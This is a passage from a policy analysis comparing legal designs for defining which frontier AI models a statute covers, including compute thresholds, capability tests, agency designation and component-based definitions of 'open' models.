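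The nondelegation doctrine, an older limit, is easier to satisfy. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has only twice struck down statutes for lacking one, both times in 1935. It applied the same test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

Careful drafting can deal with much of this. Congress could name the agency, state the dangers it should consider, and expressly allow it to change the number, replace the measure or add capability tests. The agency would then have written permission to make the change that the imagined bureau could not defend. Congress would be giving the agency a good deal of power, but it would be doing so openly.

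Even with clear authority, an agency could still be slow. It usually has to take public comments, and White House review of an important regulation typically takes several months. An agency can skip some steps for "good cause", and the Bureau of Industry and Security waived the normal 30-day wait when it restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2023. Congress can also shorten the procedure or set a deadline in the statute.

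These limits apply to federal agencies and do not govern what California's Legislature may delegate to a state agency, so they did not force the Legislature to drop the Attorney General's rulemaking power from SB 53. A better reason for caution about delegating is that a state agency may not know enough to update the definition well. The Institute for Law & AI raises this concern in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). It recommends naming a competent body, giving it enough resources, and setting the procedure and timetable for reviews so that companies know when the rules might change.

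### A capability definition from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Maldonado proposes a capability-based definition that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would maintain in consultation with companies. She proposes it partly because the number of models above the compute threshold is growing. She cites an Epoch AI projection that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. She also worries that separate state and federal definitions will diverge.

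The Center has relevant experience testing models. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Center found DeepSeek's models far easier to hijack and jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. California's threshold did not cover the DeepSeek models. A definition based on capability alone might not cover them either, because being easy to hijack is a weakness rather than a capability. A definition that tracked risk would have to consider both capabilities and weaknesses.

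The proposal's main weakness is that developers can't be sure before training a model whether the law will cover it, because they can't test it yet. The Center could reduce this problem by publishing each year the amount of compute at which it expects new models to reach the listed capabilities. Developers planning a larger training run would prepare as if the law covered them, and test results would later determine whether it did. This would resemble the EU's rebuttable presumption, except that officials would revise the figure on a fixed schedule.

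The companies that the Center consulted would be helping to decide whether the law applied to them, and smaller developers might again have less influence. To make the Center more accountable, Congress could require it to publish its drafts, the comments it received and its reasons. Congress would also have to say whether the definition was binding. Companies could dispute it in court if it were only guidance, but to issue it as a regulation, the Center would need rulemaking power and would have to follow the slower procedure.

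### Case-by-case designation

Officials can also name covered models one at a time. The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered" under Executive Order 14409. At its best, designation works better than any general definition, because officials can consider everything they know about a model, including its safeguards and number of users.

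However, designation gives developers little warning. A company may finish training a model before learning that it should have been taking precautions. Designation also takes officials a lot of work. They could examine ten models a year closely, but if Epoch AI is right about 2030, they would need another test to decide which of 200 models to look at first.

Whether a designation is fair depends mostly on the procedure. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons, or it can go to the EU's courts. The American order creates no enforceable rights, and the criteria are classified. Without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether officials treated two rival companies alike.

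A ballot measure proposed in California, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, combines several of these approaches. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), it would create an AI Safety Commission with authority over companies that are large enough and also control systems above a capability threshold set by the commission. The text of the act lists several tests of size, including $500 million in yearly AI research spending, more than 500 AI staff, and training with more than 10^26 operations "or the adjusted threshold set by Commission regulation". A company can easily check its own size, but because both conditions must be met, even a company that passed every size test would have to wait for the commission to set the capability threshold before it knew whether it was covered.

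| Design | Can a developer tell in advance? | Does it track risk? | How does it change? | Who is accountable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold in a statute (SB 53) | Yes | Loosely, and less well over time | New legislation | Legislators |
| Compute presumption plus designation (AI Act) | Mostly, above the threshold | Better, if the Commission uses its powers | Delegated act or individual decision | The Commission, subject to a veto and the courts |
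| Compute *or* capability (SB 1047, May 2024) | Partly | Better for efficient models | New legislation | Legislators |
| Compute *and* cost (SB 1047, final) | Yes | Misses cheap but capable models | Agency changes the compute threshold only | Agency and its board; legislators for the cost floor |
| Capability definition from the Center | Not before training | Well, if the tests are good | Regular updates by the Center | Depends on how Congress drafts it |
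| Designation alone | No | Potentially very well | Individual decisions | Officials, if they publish their reasons |

Lawmakers can combine these designs. For example, a statute could set a compute threshold for duties that begin during training, and let an agency add or remove individual models after testing them. The agency could revise the threshold every year, but each new figure would apply only to training runs that began at least six months later, so the threshold for a run would not change after it started. If the agency did nothing, the old figure would stay in force, as in SB 1047.

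The delay would let a company avoid a stricter threshold by starting a large run just before it took effect. Designation would cover that model if officials knew about it. Requiring companies to notify the agency of large training runs, with a cutoff set well below the main threshold, would help officials find out.

### Naming the released parts instead of saying "open"

People use "open" for different things, so revising a number would not help define it. A statute could avoid the word and name the parts of a model that a developer must release and the rights that users must have. NTIA came close to this in 2024 when it studied models with "widely available model weights", a phrase that made clear that the training data was irrelevant.

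The right list depends on why the law mentions openness at all:

| Purpose of the exemption or benefit | What the developer must release | What users must be allowed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Excluding technology that is already public from export control | Weights that anyone can obtain | Nothing in particular |
| Sparing a developer from informing companies that build on its model | Weights, architecture and instructions for use | Use, modify and redistribute the model, including commercially |
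| Sparing a developer from documenting training for regulators | An account of how it trained and tested the model | Read and quote the account |
| Supporting research into how models learn | Training data, training code and checkpoints | Study the materials and publish the results |

Moonshot's Kimi K3 would meet only the first of these tests for certain, because its licence restricts some commercial uses. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B would probably meet the second as well. Ai2's Olmo 3 would apparently meet all four. A developer could work out before release which tests its model would meet, since it chooses what to publish, and nobody would have to decide whether the model is "really" open.

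A statute could instead adopt the Open Source Initiative's definition or one of the classes in the Model Openness Framework. This would save drafting and use terms that developers already know. But each class requires several components to be released, so a developer that withheld one could lose an exemption even if that component had nothing to do with the exemption's purpose. If the statute also adopted future versions automatically, a private organisation could change companies' legal duties without a vote by legislators.

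Naming the parts would still leave some doubtful cases. A developer could publish two vague paragraphs and call them an account of its training, so the law would need to specify how much detail is enough. "Weights that anyone can obtain" would leave unclear whether weights behind a download form or leaked copies count. The drafter could address both explicitly, for example by stating that weights count as available only if the developer published them itself and anyone can download them without its approval.

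The list could also go out of date. Developers now improve models with reinforcement learning, and reproducing that work requires the practice tasks and the programs that score the answers, which a list written around text data could easily omit. The law could let an agency add such parts for future releases. Existing releases should keep their status, because a developer that published everything required at the time may no longer have the newly required parts.
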